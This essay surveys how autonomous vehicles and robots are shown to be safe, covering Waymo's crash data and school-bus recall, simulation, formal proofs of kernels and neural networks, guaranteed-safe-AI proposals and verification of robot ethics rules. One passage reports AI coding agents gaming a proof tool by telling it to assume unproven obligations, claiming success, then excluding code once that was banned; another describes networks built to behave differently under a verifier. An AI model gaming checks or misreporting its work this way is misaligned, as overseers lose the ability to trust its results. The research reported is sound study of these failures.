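One objection is that driverless taxis are sometimes empty, so fewer people are in them to get hurt. Waymo answers that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that they have deployed less often by about the same margin. Koopman and Widen raise a second objection, that modern safety equipment may explain a driverless fleet's record. An insurance study by Swiss Re and Waymo compared the taxis with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Over 25 million miles, the taxis had 90% fewer injury claims than those newer cars and 92% fewer than human-driven cars in general, so newer equipment seems to explain very little of the difference.

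The comparison with average drivers is harder to defend, because the British and United Nations rules set the standard at a careful and competent driver. Waymo says that nobody can calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state. That is a fair explanation, but the crash data alone don't show that its cars meet the stricter standard.

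A low death rate remains the hardest to demonstrate. The 271 million miles are almost exactly the distance that Kalra and Paddock required, but their figure assumes no deaths and a car that never changed. At the national rate, human drivers would have been involved in about three deaths over that distance. A fleet no safer than those drivers would still have about a one-in-five chance of at most one death. Waymo says it has too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths. Its cars have also been involved in at least one fatal crash. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026) reports that in August another car struck a man in Dallas and threw him into a Waymo. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so by its own method such a crash belongs in the total, though the taxi may have done nothing wrong.

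### The school-bus fault

A fleet can have a low crash rate and still contain a fault that makes every car break the same traffic rule. In Texas, drivers must stop and stay stopped for a school bus that is flashing its red lights. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, describes how its cars came to break this rule. The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. On 20 August 2025, Waymo released software with a new way of predicting what other road users would do. This change sometimes caused the software to treat a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking it, so the car drove on while the bus's stop arm was still out.

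All 3,067 cars had the fault. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions, so the fault added no crashes to the statistics. When NHTSA opened an investigation in October, it noted that the fleet had passed 100 million miles in July, a month before the faulty release. Those miles were good evidence about the old software, but they couldn't reveal a fault introduced by the new release. Littlewood recommends treating every release as a new program. At the two million miles a week that NHTSA reported, Waymo would then have to leave its software unchanged for more than two and a half years to reach 275 million miles.

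Testers also need to count relevant encounters here, rather than miles. To show that a car illegally passes fewer than one in a thousand stopped school buses, they need 3,000 encounters with stopped school buses without an illegal pass. Ordinary driving doesn't count towards that total.

Waymo installed a fix between 5 and 17 November. A week later, in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, NHTSA official Topka (2025) asked the company about 19 incidents that the Austin school district had documented. The violations continued. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes one on 12 January. The car stopped for the bus and sent a query to a remote human assistant in Michigan about whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant answered no, and the car drove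 past, as did five human drivers. Repairing the prediction software could not have prevented this violation, because this time a person made the mistake.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 cars to examine whether the fix had worked. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the fix was in place. In one, a car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing. Waymo says it has had no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). That is encouraging, but schools close for much of the summer, and a violation leads to a citation only if somebody records it.

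Waymo has had other faults of this kind. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) says that on faster roads the cars might slow down for a flooded lane without stopping. Another NHTSA recall notice says that they might drive at speed into a closed construction zone on a freeway, and that Waymo restricted freeway driving while it worked on a remedy. The company's crash comparison excludes freeways, so even a perfect result would not have revealed the construction zone fault.

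Even so, an 82% reduction in injury crashes means that hundreds of people escaped injury, and the school-bus fault, as far as anyone knows, hurt nobody. But the crash rate is an average over everything the cars did, so a fault with a rare trigger barely affects it until the trigger becomes common or someone is in the car's path.

### What simulated miles can add

A company that can't accumulate real miles fast enough can simulate them. By 2020 Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles but had driven only 20 million on real roads. In simulation, engineers can rerun a dangerous moment thousands of times with small changes, put a child behind every parked car, and test each new release on the same situations before it drives on public roads.

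By the rule of three, 10 billion simulated miles without a death would put the death rate below 0.03 per 100 million miles, far below the human rate. But that is the rate inside the simulator. The claim about real roads is closer to:

real failure rate ≤ 3/n + rate of failures that the simulator cannot reproduce

More simulated driving shrinks only the first term. The second depends on whether the simulator models sensors, road surfaces and human reactions accurately, and whether it presents situations about as often as they occur in the real world. If once every 50 million miles a car meets a deadly situation that nobody thought to simulate, and it fails half the time, that alone adds one death per 100 million miles, which is about the human rate, and a trillion simulated miles would not reveal it.

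Engineers can check a simulator by comparing its predictions with what happens on the road. This works for hard braking and minor collisions, which happen often enough to measure. For deaths, they have to assume that a simulator that predicts common events correctly also predicts rare ones correctly, because checking directly would take the hundreds of millions of miles of driving that simulation was supposed to avoid.

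Waymo has also reconstructed fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and put its own software in the drivers' place. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are useful evidence that the cars avoid many of the mistakes that kill people now, but they can't show how often the cars make mistakes of their own, because every crash in the sample began with a human driver. For example, no reconstruction of human crashes would have included a car that stops correctly for a school bus and then drives on to get out of its way.

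Simulation can still strengthen a case that also rests on other evidence. Zhao and colleagues propose that, before road tests begin, an assessor should gain confidence from failure-free simulated driving, but only as much as the simulator's own record justifies. The assessor then needs fewer real miles to reach the same conclusion, but any mistaken belief about the simulator also affects that conclusion.

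## What can mathematical proof rule out?

Testing covers only the situations that come up, so Waymo's cars could have driven another hundred million miles without showing how they would respond to every stopped school bus. A formal proof covers every case its mathematical model describes, including cases nobody would think to test. Engineers have used proofs to rule out whole kinds of error in small programs. For machines that rely on cameras, they have mostly proved conditional statements, such as that an aircraft will land safely if its camera is never off by more than a certain amount.

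### Proving that a door stays shut

Suppose a driverless shuttle is either stopped or moving, and its door is either open or closed. The controller opens the door only if the shuttle is stopped, and lets the shuttle start only if the door is closed. The door may close and the shuttle may stop at any time. The specification is that the door is never open while the shuttle is moving.

In **model checking**, a computer visits every state that the system can reach. The shuttle begins stopped with its door closed. From there, either the door opens or the shuttle starts. An open door can then only close, and a moving shuttle can only stop, which returns the shuttle to its first state. The computer has visited all three reachable states and found none in which the shuttle moves with its door open. Testers could never rule this out by trying every sequence of commands, because with four possible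 commands (open, close, start and stop), there are 4¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰, sequences of 100 commands.

This result assumes that commands arrive one at a time. Suppose "open" and "start" arrive in the same millisecond, and the controller checks both before acting on either. The shuttle is stopped and the door is closed, so both commands pass, and the door opens as the shuttle pulls away. A tester could press buttons for a year without producing this timing. A model checker would find the problem immediately, but only if the engineer's model allowed simultaneous commands.

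**Theorem proving** uses a logical argument instead of checking every state. The engineer looks for an invariant, a condition that stays true, such as "every door is closed or the shuttle is stopped". It is true at the beginning, and no single command can make it false if it was true before, so it stays true after any number of commands. This argument works for any number of doors. A model checker that visits states one by one has to consider about a million for a train with 20 doors, because each door doubles the number of states in which the train is stopped. However, somebody has to find the invariant and write out the argument in enough detail for a program called a proof assistant to check every step.

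### A verified kernel and a verified compiler

In 2009 a team at the Australian research centre NICTA completed a proof of this kind for seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system. A microkernel controls which programs can use which parts of the computer, so it can stop a fault in a robot's camera software from spreading to its brakes. The team proved that the kernel's C code does only what its specification allows. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) summarised this result as "0 bugs" on a slide in *seL4 Formal Verification of an OS Kernel*, with the footnote "conditions apply".

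The proof of the seL4 kernel covers 7,500 of its 8,700 lines of C. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, the proof leaves out the code that starts up the machine and 600 lines of assembly code. The proof is 200,000 lines long, or about 27 lines for each verified line of C, and the whole project took about 25 person-years. The first version of the C code took two weeks to write. NICTA (2009) estimated that a team with the finished tools could repeat the verification in about six person-years. It also reported that testing found 16 bugs and verification found about 460, of which 160 were in the C code, about 150 in the design and about 150 in the specification.

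The team has had to keep updating the proof because a change to the kernel can invalidate part of it. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014) report that they did this for almost a decade. *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, describes how they also extended the proof to the binary machine code, so users no longer have to trust the compiler that translates the C code.

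Another way to deal with the compiler is to verify it. The computer scientist Xavier Leroy did this with CompCert, proving that the machine code it produces behaves as the C source requires. The first version took roughly three person-years. Yang and colleagues later tested C compilers with randomly generated programs and found more than 325 bugs (*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, 2011). In about six years of processor time testing CompCert, they found no case in which the verified parts translated a program wrongly. The bugs they did find in CompCert were in unverified parts or came from an incomplete description of the processor.

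*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) found the same pattern. It examined three verified systems that run across several networked computers and found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results. Eleven were in the unverified code that connected the verified programs to the operating system and the network, three were in specifications, and two were in the verification tools. The study found none in the protocols that the developers had proved correct. The proofs did what they were supposed to do, but bugs outside those protocols could still make the systems fail for their users.

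### AI agents that write proofs

*Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) argues that verified software is rare mainly because people have had to write the proofs by hand. Language models are changing this by writing proofs themselves. Some of these proofs are nonsense, but a proof assistant rejects those, so, as *ProofCoder* (2026) points out, the result is a failed attempt rather than a hidden bug. Earlier systems placed the model inside a search strategy that researchers had designed by hand. *Harnessing Code Agents* reports that general coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex get better results without such a strategy.

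In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had AI agents write and verify security software, including encryption routines and a secure messaging client. A tool called GNATprove turned the requirements into 49,280 proof obligations, which are statements that must all be true for the code to be correct, and proved all of them. Philipp supervised the agents but wrote no code or proofs. Supervision took about six hours for an encryption scheme called FrodoKEM, while a junior developer had needed about 240 working hours for a comparable job. The supervised version therefore took about one-fortieth of the human time, or about one-twentieth including the work of reviewing and preparing the agents' instructions. Philipp calls this single comparison illustrative only.

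Most of these proofs also establish much less than the proof of seL4. For nearly all the newer encryption schemes and all the network protocols, the proofs show that the program will not fail through errors such as reading outside its memory, but not that it computes the right answer. GNATprove showed that the code computes the right function in only a few simpler components, such as the AES cipher.

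The agents also cheated. When one could not prove some obligations, it inserted a command telling GNATprove to assume they were true, and reported success. After Philipp noticed this and banned it, the agent began excluding pieces of code from the proof. He couldn't ban exclusions outright, because some code, such as the part that handles network connections, has to be excluded. So a person still has to check what the agent left out.

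Model fees can be a problem too. Philipp paid about 150 euros for three of the modules, while *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (2026) calls the fees for existing proof agents prohibitively high. The difference may come from the kind of proof, since automatic solvers handled nearly all of Philipp's obligations and the agents had to write out only a few proofs step by step. If costs keep falling, the biggest benefit for autonomous machines may be the ability to redo proofs when software changes. *ProofCoder* notes that changes to a program can invalidate its proof, which makes hand-written proofs impractical for a car whose software changes every few weeks.

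### Aircraft that must not report "clear of conflict"

A neural network has no readable rules from which to build an invariant, but engineers can still prove facts about its outputs for a given range of inputs. The standard example is a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers replaced a table of over two gigabytes with 45 small networks that together need less than three megabytes. Each network takes in the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and the two speeds, and scores five pieces of advice (clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right). The system then gives the advice with the lowest score.

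*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) checked ten properties of these networks. One was that a network never reports "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is approaching head-on. The paper defined this as the other aircraft being 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of straight ahead, and flying almost directly towards the first. The first aircraft flies at 980 feet per second or more, and the other at 960 or more. Because the inputs are continuous, these bounds contain infinitely many situations, so simulations could not test them all.

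Each network contains 300 units called ReLUs. A ReLU passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative number with zero. If we knew which of the two each unit was doing, the network would reduce to a linear formula, and a standard algorithm could quickly check whether any input within the bounds breaks the property. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations, about 10⁹⁰.

Reluplex, a program by Katz and colleagues, avoids searching most of these cases by calculating limits on the number each unit receives. For example, if a unit receives 3x − 1 and x is between 1 and 2, that number is between 2 and 5, so the negative case never arises. Where the limits leave both cases open, the program may have to split the problem in two and search each half. Splitting on about a tenth of the units was often enough to settle the rest. The search ends when the program finds an input that breaks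 the property or has ruled out every case.

Katz and colleagues proved the head-on property for all 42 networks on which they tried it, in just under eight hours. A property about distant, slow aircraft held for 41 networks, but the program ran out of time on the other four. For another property, they found an input on which the network's advice was inconsistent with the original table. These results don't support the broader claim in Robohub's *Perfecting self-driving cars* that researchers proved that a collision-avoidance system with neural networks "will always respond correctly". The head-on proof, for example, doesn't cover an aircraft 1,400 feet away.

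### What verification tools can do now

Researchers compare these tools in an annual competition called VNN-COMP. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that seven tools completed the 2025 competition and that α,β-CROWN, from a team led by the University of Illinois, won. It won again in 2026 against 12 others. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that it solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. Vibecheck, which researchers at Stony Brook University created in two months using Claude Code, came second with 3,108 solved problems. The tools had 116 seconds for each ACAS Xu problem, some of which originally took days.

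The networks have also grown, from about 13,000 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) in each ACAS Xu network to 138 million in the largest network in the 2026 competition. But many of the properties concern tiny changes to one input. In one set of problems, a robot's camera moves by as little as a hundredth of a millimetre, and the tool must prove that the network still recognises the same object. In another, each colour value in an image may change by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary digital picture. The two networks in that set classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly, and proving that their answers are stable doesn't make them accurate. Such proofs also don't cover a curb ramp under snow, because snow changes the picture far more than the proofs allow.

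These proofs usually also assume that the network calculates with real numbers. Computers use floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits, so the order of operations can change the result. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) give an example in *No Soundness in the Real World*. In double precision, a computer that works out 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ from left to right gets 0, because it has no room to store the extra 1. If it subtracts first, it gets 1. Graphics chips run many operations in parallel and may add the same numbers in a different order each time.

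Such differences are normally tiny, but somebody can exploit them. Szász and colleagues built networks that detect the order or precision of the calculations and change their answers accordingly. Such a network can behave well in the verifier's model but misclassify most inputs on the chip where it runs. Every verifier they tested missed this. An accidental fault of this size seems unlikely, so the result matters most to a company that installs a network from a supplier it doesn't trust. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) suggests either verifying the exact arithmetic the machine will perform or using simplified networks that avoid floating-point numbers.

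### Landing with an imperfect camera

Researchers have no specification to prove for many neural networks that process camera images, because nobody can define a runway or a curb ramp in terms of pixels. Sayan Mitra, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, and his colleagues instead set a limit on how wrong the network's estimates may be and prove that the machine is safe as long as the network stays within it. They call this limit a perception contract. Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* compares it to a speedometer that is never off by more than 5 miles per hour. A driver can be sure of not speeding by always keeping the reading 5 below the limit.

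*Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) defines the contract with two conditions. M(x) is the set of estimates that the contract allows when the machine's true state is x.

- Conformance: in every state x and every environment that the contract covers, the network's estimate is in M(x).
- Correctness: the machine stays safe even if the estimate can be anything in M(x).

A proof can establish correctness because the aircraft's motion and the control software follow known equations. Conformance depends on how a complicated network reacts to light and weather, so it can't be proved and is measured on samples instead. *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (2021) had already used a similar approach for a lane-keeping car, learning the limits from pairs of true positions and camera estimates.

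Li and colleagues applied the method to a simulated aircraft that uses a camera to land. Their program learned a contract from 40,000 samples with different light levels and sun positions, then discarded the lighting conditions in which it couldn't prove a safe landing. In some of these, glare hid the runway's features. All 30 simulated landings in the remaining conditions were safe, but 8 out of 10 in the discarded conditions were unsafe.

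The guarantee holds only if the network always keeps to the contract, but just 92.4% of the 40,000 estimates were within the limits. In the 30 landings, 98.6% were, which still leaves about 14 bad estimates out of roughly 1,000 in each landing. The landings may have been safe anyway because good estimates soon followed the bad ones, but the proof doesn't cover this, so the evidence that they were safe comes from simulation. The measured percentages also apply only to conditions like those in the samples. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) still checks conformance with data rather than by proof.

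Even so, engineers can use the method to learn which conditions to avoid and how accurate the camera has to be, which is more useful than knowing only that the last 30 landings went well.

### Where proofs stop

Rice's theorem, from 1953, states that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program has a given property, if the property concerns what the program computes and some programs have it while others don't. A similar argument shows that no algorithm can tell, for every controller, whether it would ever open the door of a moving shuttle, though this may be possible for some controllers. Suppose an algorithm could do this for every controller. Take any program P and build a controller that first runs P, disconnected from the door, and then opens the door while the shuttle is moving. This controller opens the door if and only if P finishes, so the algorithm could tell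 whether any program finishes. Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

Rice's theorem rules out a method that works for *every* program, but people can still prove properties of a particular program, as the seL4 team did. Engineers can write programs that are easy to verify, and a verification tool can return "unknown" when it fails. The theorem doesn't apply to networks like those in ACAS Xu, which always finish after a fixed number of steps. Checking such a network is possible in principle, but Katz and colleagues showed that the problem is NP-complete, which means roughly that no known method is fast in the worst case.

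The model of the physical world is a more serious limit. Luckcuck uses the term "reality gap" for the difference between engineers' models of the environment and the real thing, and calls the environment arguably the biggest external challenge in verifying an autonomous system. In *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer argued that no proof can close this gap:

1. A proof establishes only what follows from its assumptions.
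2. A running program is a physical process, and only observation can show whether a physical machine fits the assumptions.
3. So no proof can guarantee what a physical machine will do.

James Fetzer concluded that using program verification to guarantee performance with complete reliability was "not even a theoretical possibility". A group of computer scientists replied in an angry letter that he had misrepresented their field. The logician Jon Barwise pointed out that every use of mathematics has the same gap between a model and the thing it describes. Others extended their proofs from programs down to the processor's design, which reduces the number of physical assumptions but doesn't eliminate them.

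Fetzer is right that a proof can't guarantee zero failures, but that isn't a reason to stop using proofs. An engineer's calculations can't guarantee that a bridge will stand either, because the steel might be bad, but nobody would build a large bridge without them. If the verified shuttle does open its door while moving, the engineers know that one of their assumptions was false, perhaps that the speed sensor was working. They may also discover an assumption they didn't know they had made. In 2018 researchers announced Spectre, an attack that steals data by measuring tiny differences in a processor's timing. The proof of seL4 gave no protection against it, because the model of the processor didn't include timing.

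A proof can also miss an error that the specification doesn't cover. Philipp's agents wrote a program for SSH, a protocol for secure connections, and swapped two fields in the formula for its encryption keys. GNATprove proved every obligation because none concerned the order of the fields. The mistake was discovered when the program tried to exchange encrypted messages with someone else's software. For a robot on a sidewalk, it is harder to know what to specify. In *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020) said that it was not yet possible to turn written safety standards into specifications that a computer could check, and ethical rules raise further problems.

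Finally, the verification tool may be wrong. Fonseca and colleagues found that one tool could accept an incorrect program. In the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues recorded one wrong or unsupported answer from α,β-CROWN, none from Vibecheck and 94 from NeuralSAT, which came fourth. They usually don't know the right answers in advance, so they may have missed some errors. Proof assistants reduce this danger by passing every step through a small program that people can inspect closely. The competition's organisers hope eventually to require neural-network verifiers to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

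### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending this approach to powerful AI systems. Before using such a system, developers would provide a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world; a safety specification, which states what effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be probabilistic, for example that the system has less than a one-in-a-million chance of causing a certain harm. The British research agency ARIA has committed £59 million to a programme based on similar ideas.

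The main objection is that nobody can build a good enough world model. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that a proof that an AI system won't cause serious harm would require detailed models of things like human bodies and societies, along with accurate data about their current state, which even a very capable AI could not deduce. He also doubts that anyone could learn much about a physical machine from a proof without thoroughly inspecting the machine.

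The force of this objection depends on how likely the model is to be wrong:

chance of harm ≤ chance proved from the model + chance that the model is wrong

Suppose a proof shows that the chance of harm is at most one in a million if the model is complete, but there is a 1% chance that the model leaves out something important. Then we can conclude only that the chance of harm is at most slightly over 1%. Proving a lower limit with the same model would hardly change that figure.

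Supporters reply that a world model doesn't have to be detailed if it is cautious. A model of a street could assume that pedestrians may move in any direction at any speed up to a sprint. If a car is safe under that assumption, engineers don't need to model why people cross roads. Supporters also suggest monitoring the system and switching to a simple backup if something happens that the model rules out. This seems workable when engineers can name the dangerous events and measure them, as they can with collisions or overloaded power lines. The approach is much harder to apply when an AI system could cause harm by persuading people or inventing something, because nobody knows how to put a cautious limit on what might follow. A model can also be so cautious that a verifier may be unable to prove any moving car safe.

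Progress on the three parts has been uneven. AI agents can now write many proofs cheaply, and verification tools can handle networks thousands of times larger than those in ACAS Xu. But people still have to check specifications by hand, as Philipp did, and modeling just one camera, one runway and two kinds of light for the landing system took a lot of work.

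## Can ethical conduct be specified and checked?

Engineers have so far mostly proved that machines meet specifications about mechanical or computational events, such as a door opening on a moving shuttle or a program reading outside its memory. A delivery robot could meet all of these specifications and still leave a wheelchair user stranded in the road. To treat that kind of error as an ethical failure, engineers have to write down what ethical conduct requires of the robot, then check that the robot does it, as they would check its brakes. Researchers have tried this with small and simulated robots. They have become good at showing that a robot follows its rules, but have made much less progress in establishing whether those rules are right.

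### The same standard as safety

Dennis and Fisher (2018) make the main argument for checking ethics as carefully as safety in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*. We already demand thorough verification of systems that could kill people, because nearly every society values human well-being. If a community also treats something else as a moral value, such as privacy, it considers that critically important too. They argue that a system that could seriously damage people's privacy therefore deserves the same scrutiny as one that could injure them.

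Dennis and Fisher's argument seems right about what is worth checking, because it covers only serious damage and doesn't make minor failures, such as a cold dinner, a moral matter. But engineers verify safety thoroughly partly because they know what a collision is and can often predict one. Dennis and Fisher concede that simulation, which works for collisions, does not work for risks to someone's free will and probably isn't enough for privacy within a family. An engineer could therefore accept their argument and still have no way to meet the standard it sets.

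They also point out that people can easily make mistakes in both writing and implementing the rules. One care robot had only six possible actions, such as recharging itself or reminding a patient to take medicine, but the principle for comparing them had to distinguish 13 combinations of ethical considerations.

### Harms that come to light after release

Luckcuck is stricter about timing and claims that leaving ethical harms for the operation phase is unethical by definition. That depends on what the makers could have known. A company does wrong if it releases a robot that causes a harm the company knew about or could easily have found. But suppose a robot's warning chirp passes tests with hundreds of people, and a year later a new type of hearing aid turns the chirp into a painful noise. Nobody could have discovered this harm earlier, so the makers haven't done wrong, though they would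 if they ignored the complaints.

*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) builds a similar test into a decision procedure for machines. The procedure counts a bad outcome against a decision only if another option would have avoided the harm and was foreseeably the better choice. In the paper's example, a company can either sell a beauty product or research a drug that has a 50% chance of saving lives. If it chooses the drug and the research fails, the failure doesn't count against the decision, because the company accepted that risk for a good reason.

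Luckcuck's own advice fits this weaker standard better than the words "by definition" do. An ethical black box's recordings would be of little use to investigators if designers could find every harm in advance. In *Machines That Know Right And Cannot Do Wrong*, Dennis and Slavkovik (2018) say that developers can no longer deal with unethical behaviour entirely during development, because customers now adapt off-the-shelf software to tasks and places its makers cannot predict. So the defensible version of the claim is that makers must look for findable harms before release and keep looking afterwards.

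### A robot that predicts the consequences

*Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) describes a "consequence engine", a program that simulates each action open to a robot, scores the results for everyone nearby, and steers the robot away from actions with worse results. In the paper's example, a robot and a person are both heading for a hole in the ground, and the engine scores a safe outcome as 0, a low-speed collision as 4 and a fall into the hole as 10.

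| Robot's action | Danger to the robot | Danger to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

The engine first compares the numbers in the last column. If they were all equal, no action by the robot could help the person, so it would choose one that was safe for itself. Here they differ, so the robot goes right, the action least dangerous to the person. It bumps into her, which robots normally must not do, and she doesn't fall.

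Winfield and colleagues tested this with small wheeled robots, using a second robot in place of the person and a marked square in place of the hole. Every half second, the engine simulated about 30 possible moves, each ten seconds ahead. The conditions were favorable because a laptop did the computing, an overhead tracking system supplied each robot's position, and the researchers had programmed the hole's location into the engine. In every run, the robot cut across the other robot's path, made it swerve away from the hole, and then returned to its own task.

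They then added a third robot, so that two "people" were heading for the hole at about the same time. In a blog post with the same title, Winfield (2014) reports that over 33 runs the robot saved both in 3, one in 16 and neither in 14, although it had time to save at least one. Videos of the failures showed that the robot set off towards one, detected the danger to the other, turned round, and lost so much time that it reached neither. The engine made its decision afresh every half second, so the robot was not committed to a rescue it had begun. When it did succeed, small accidental differences in starting time or position had usually determined which one it chose.

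The team decided against adding a rule for breaking ties, partly because they thought ethicists should choose such a rule, not engineers. That is a good reason to leave out a rule such as "save the child first", but a weaker reason to leave out "finish the rescue you have started", which ranks nobody above anybody else. The second rule would probably have saved someone in most of the 14 failures, whereas having no tie-breaking rule was the worst option available in this experiment.

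### What the model checker proved

Thirty-three runs cannot cover every situation, so Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, rebuilt the engine for model checking. In this method, a computer examines every state a model can reach. They shrank the arena to a 25-square grid with the hole in the middle. At each step the robot could move to any square, and each of two people had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole.

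Verification showed that the robot always reaches its destination. It could not show that nobody falls into the hole, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the person. It did show that a person never fell if the robot had registered both that the person was in danger and that it had a safe path to them. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds. It held when both people were in danger at once only because the hole on this grid always blocked the robot's way to the second person, so the condition about a safe path wasn't met. The first person never fell into the hole, and the second fell into it 72% of the time.

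They also checked the engine without a grid. They gave it four unnamed actions, each with any combination of four predicted outcomes: the person falls, the robot falls, the person is in a collision, the robot is in a collision. That makes 16 combinations per action and 16⁴, or 65,536, cases in total. In every case, the engine chose an action that would let the person fall only if every other action would too.

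This result fully answers a narrow question, whether the engine chooses correctly *given its predictions*, so a bad simulator can still lead it to a bad choice. The result also wouldn't have revealed the problem with the 14 failed rescues. When two people are in equal danger, turning towards either is equally good, so a robot that keeps switching makes a correct choice every half second until both have fallen. The grid couldn't reveal this either, because the robot crossed any distance on it in one step. Dennis and Slavkovik say that the model and the experiment gave very different probabilities, largely because their environments were very different.

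Dennis and colleagues list other limitations of their engine. It treats any harm to a person as worse than any harm to the robot, so it would let the robot be destroyed rather than come slightly too close to someone. It ignores context, which matters in a home, where a robot may have to weigh privacy against reporting a danger. It considers one action at a time, so it could move the robot into a position where every further action is bad. Somebody else also has to supply the priorities. If a programmer swapped "human" and "robot" in the list, the same method would prove that the robot reliably saves itself first. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) warns that people may deliberately design unethical robots, and proving that a robot obeys its priorities does not protect against that.

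### Rules with exceptions

A robot in somebody's bedroom needs more than scores for falls and collisions. In 2022 Townsend and colleagues proposed a method for working out what they called SLEEC rules, which combine social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms. Philosophers, lawyers and people who know the workplace write the rules in ordinary language, usually as a duty followed by exceptions. Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2023), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, use an example from a nursing home:

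- When the user asks the robot to open the curtains, it should open them,
- unless the user is undressed, in which case it keeps them closed and explains why,
- unless the user is highly distressed, in which case it opens them.

To put this into a robot, somebody has to decide exactly what "unless" means. "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome" may seem to imply that she won't attend if she is in Rome. But the speaker can add that she might join remotely, without contradiction, so the word alone doesn't settle what happens in the exceptional case. Each exception therefore needs its own instruction. Let *a* mean that the user asks, *d* that the user is dressed and *h* that the user is highly distressed. Let *o* be the duty to open the curtains, *n* the duty to keep them closed and *s* the duty to explain. The rule becomes

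(a ∧ d → o) ∧ (a ∧ ¬d ∧ ¬h → n ∧ s) ∧ (a ∧ ¬d ∧ h → o)

A computer can now work out the robot's duty from the robot's sensor data. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) argues that some earlier translations became inconsistent when a rule had more than one exception, so even the translation can introduce errors. The formula also doesn't help the robot recognise distress.

*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) fits such rules into a five-stage process. Developers list what the machine can do, work out the rules with the people concerned, check the rules against each other, build them in, and verify that the machine complies. If any stage fails permanently, the developers do not deploy the machine. This is a demanding version of the advice to treat errors as ethical failures, because a team that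 cannot find an acceptable set of rules must abandon the product.

Checking a robot's rules against each other can reveal conflicts that are easy to miss. Calinescu and colleagues describe a home-care robot that must call emergency support within two minutes of a smoke alarm, but must not call for several minutes if the user has fallen and refuses help. If she falls, refuses help, and the smoke alarm goes off thirty seconds later, the robot cannot obey both rules. They suggest cutting the ban to one minute, which removes the conflict but also gives her refusal less weight when there is no fire. An exception for smoke alarms would remove the conflict without shortening the ban in other cases. Developers can use a program to find the conflict, but not to decide which repair respects the user more.

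Some rules that each look sensible conflict only in particular circumstances. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a patient who, while the assessed risk is high, asks a robot to stop monitoring vital signs and refuses to let it alert anyone.

### Enforcing the rules while the robot runs

A robot that has passed these checks can still break a rule in use, particularly if it learns. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, add a separate program that watches the robot and overrides its plans when a rule applies. They call this program the enforcer, and they divide the situations a robot can be in into three regions:

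- **Ethics-respectful:** no rule currently calls for action.
- **Ethics-critical:** the conditions of at least one rule hold, so the robot's behaviour may become unacceptable, but a series of corrective actions would put things right.
- **Ethics-disregarding:** the behaviour is unacceptable and the robot has no way back.

The test case is a robot in a rehabilitation centre for people with diabetes. If a patient asks for food before lunch, the robot enters a critical state and has to explain why the patient must wait. If the patient's glucose is low, it must instead offer an approved snack and inform a nurse. Once it has done so, it returns to the respectful region. The condition for return is that, whatever changes, some set of duties would lead the robot back if it carried them out. The robot also needs the means to carry out those duties, so one that cannot contact a nurse may fail the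 condition however good its rules are.

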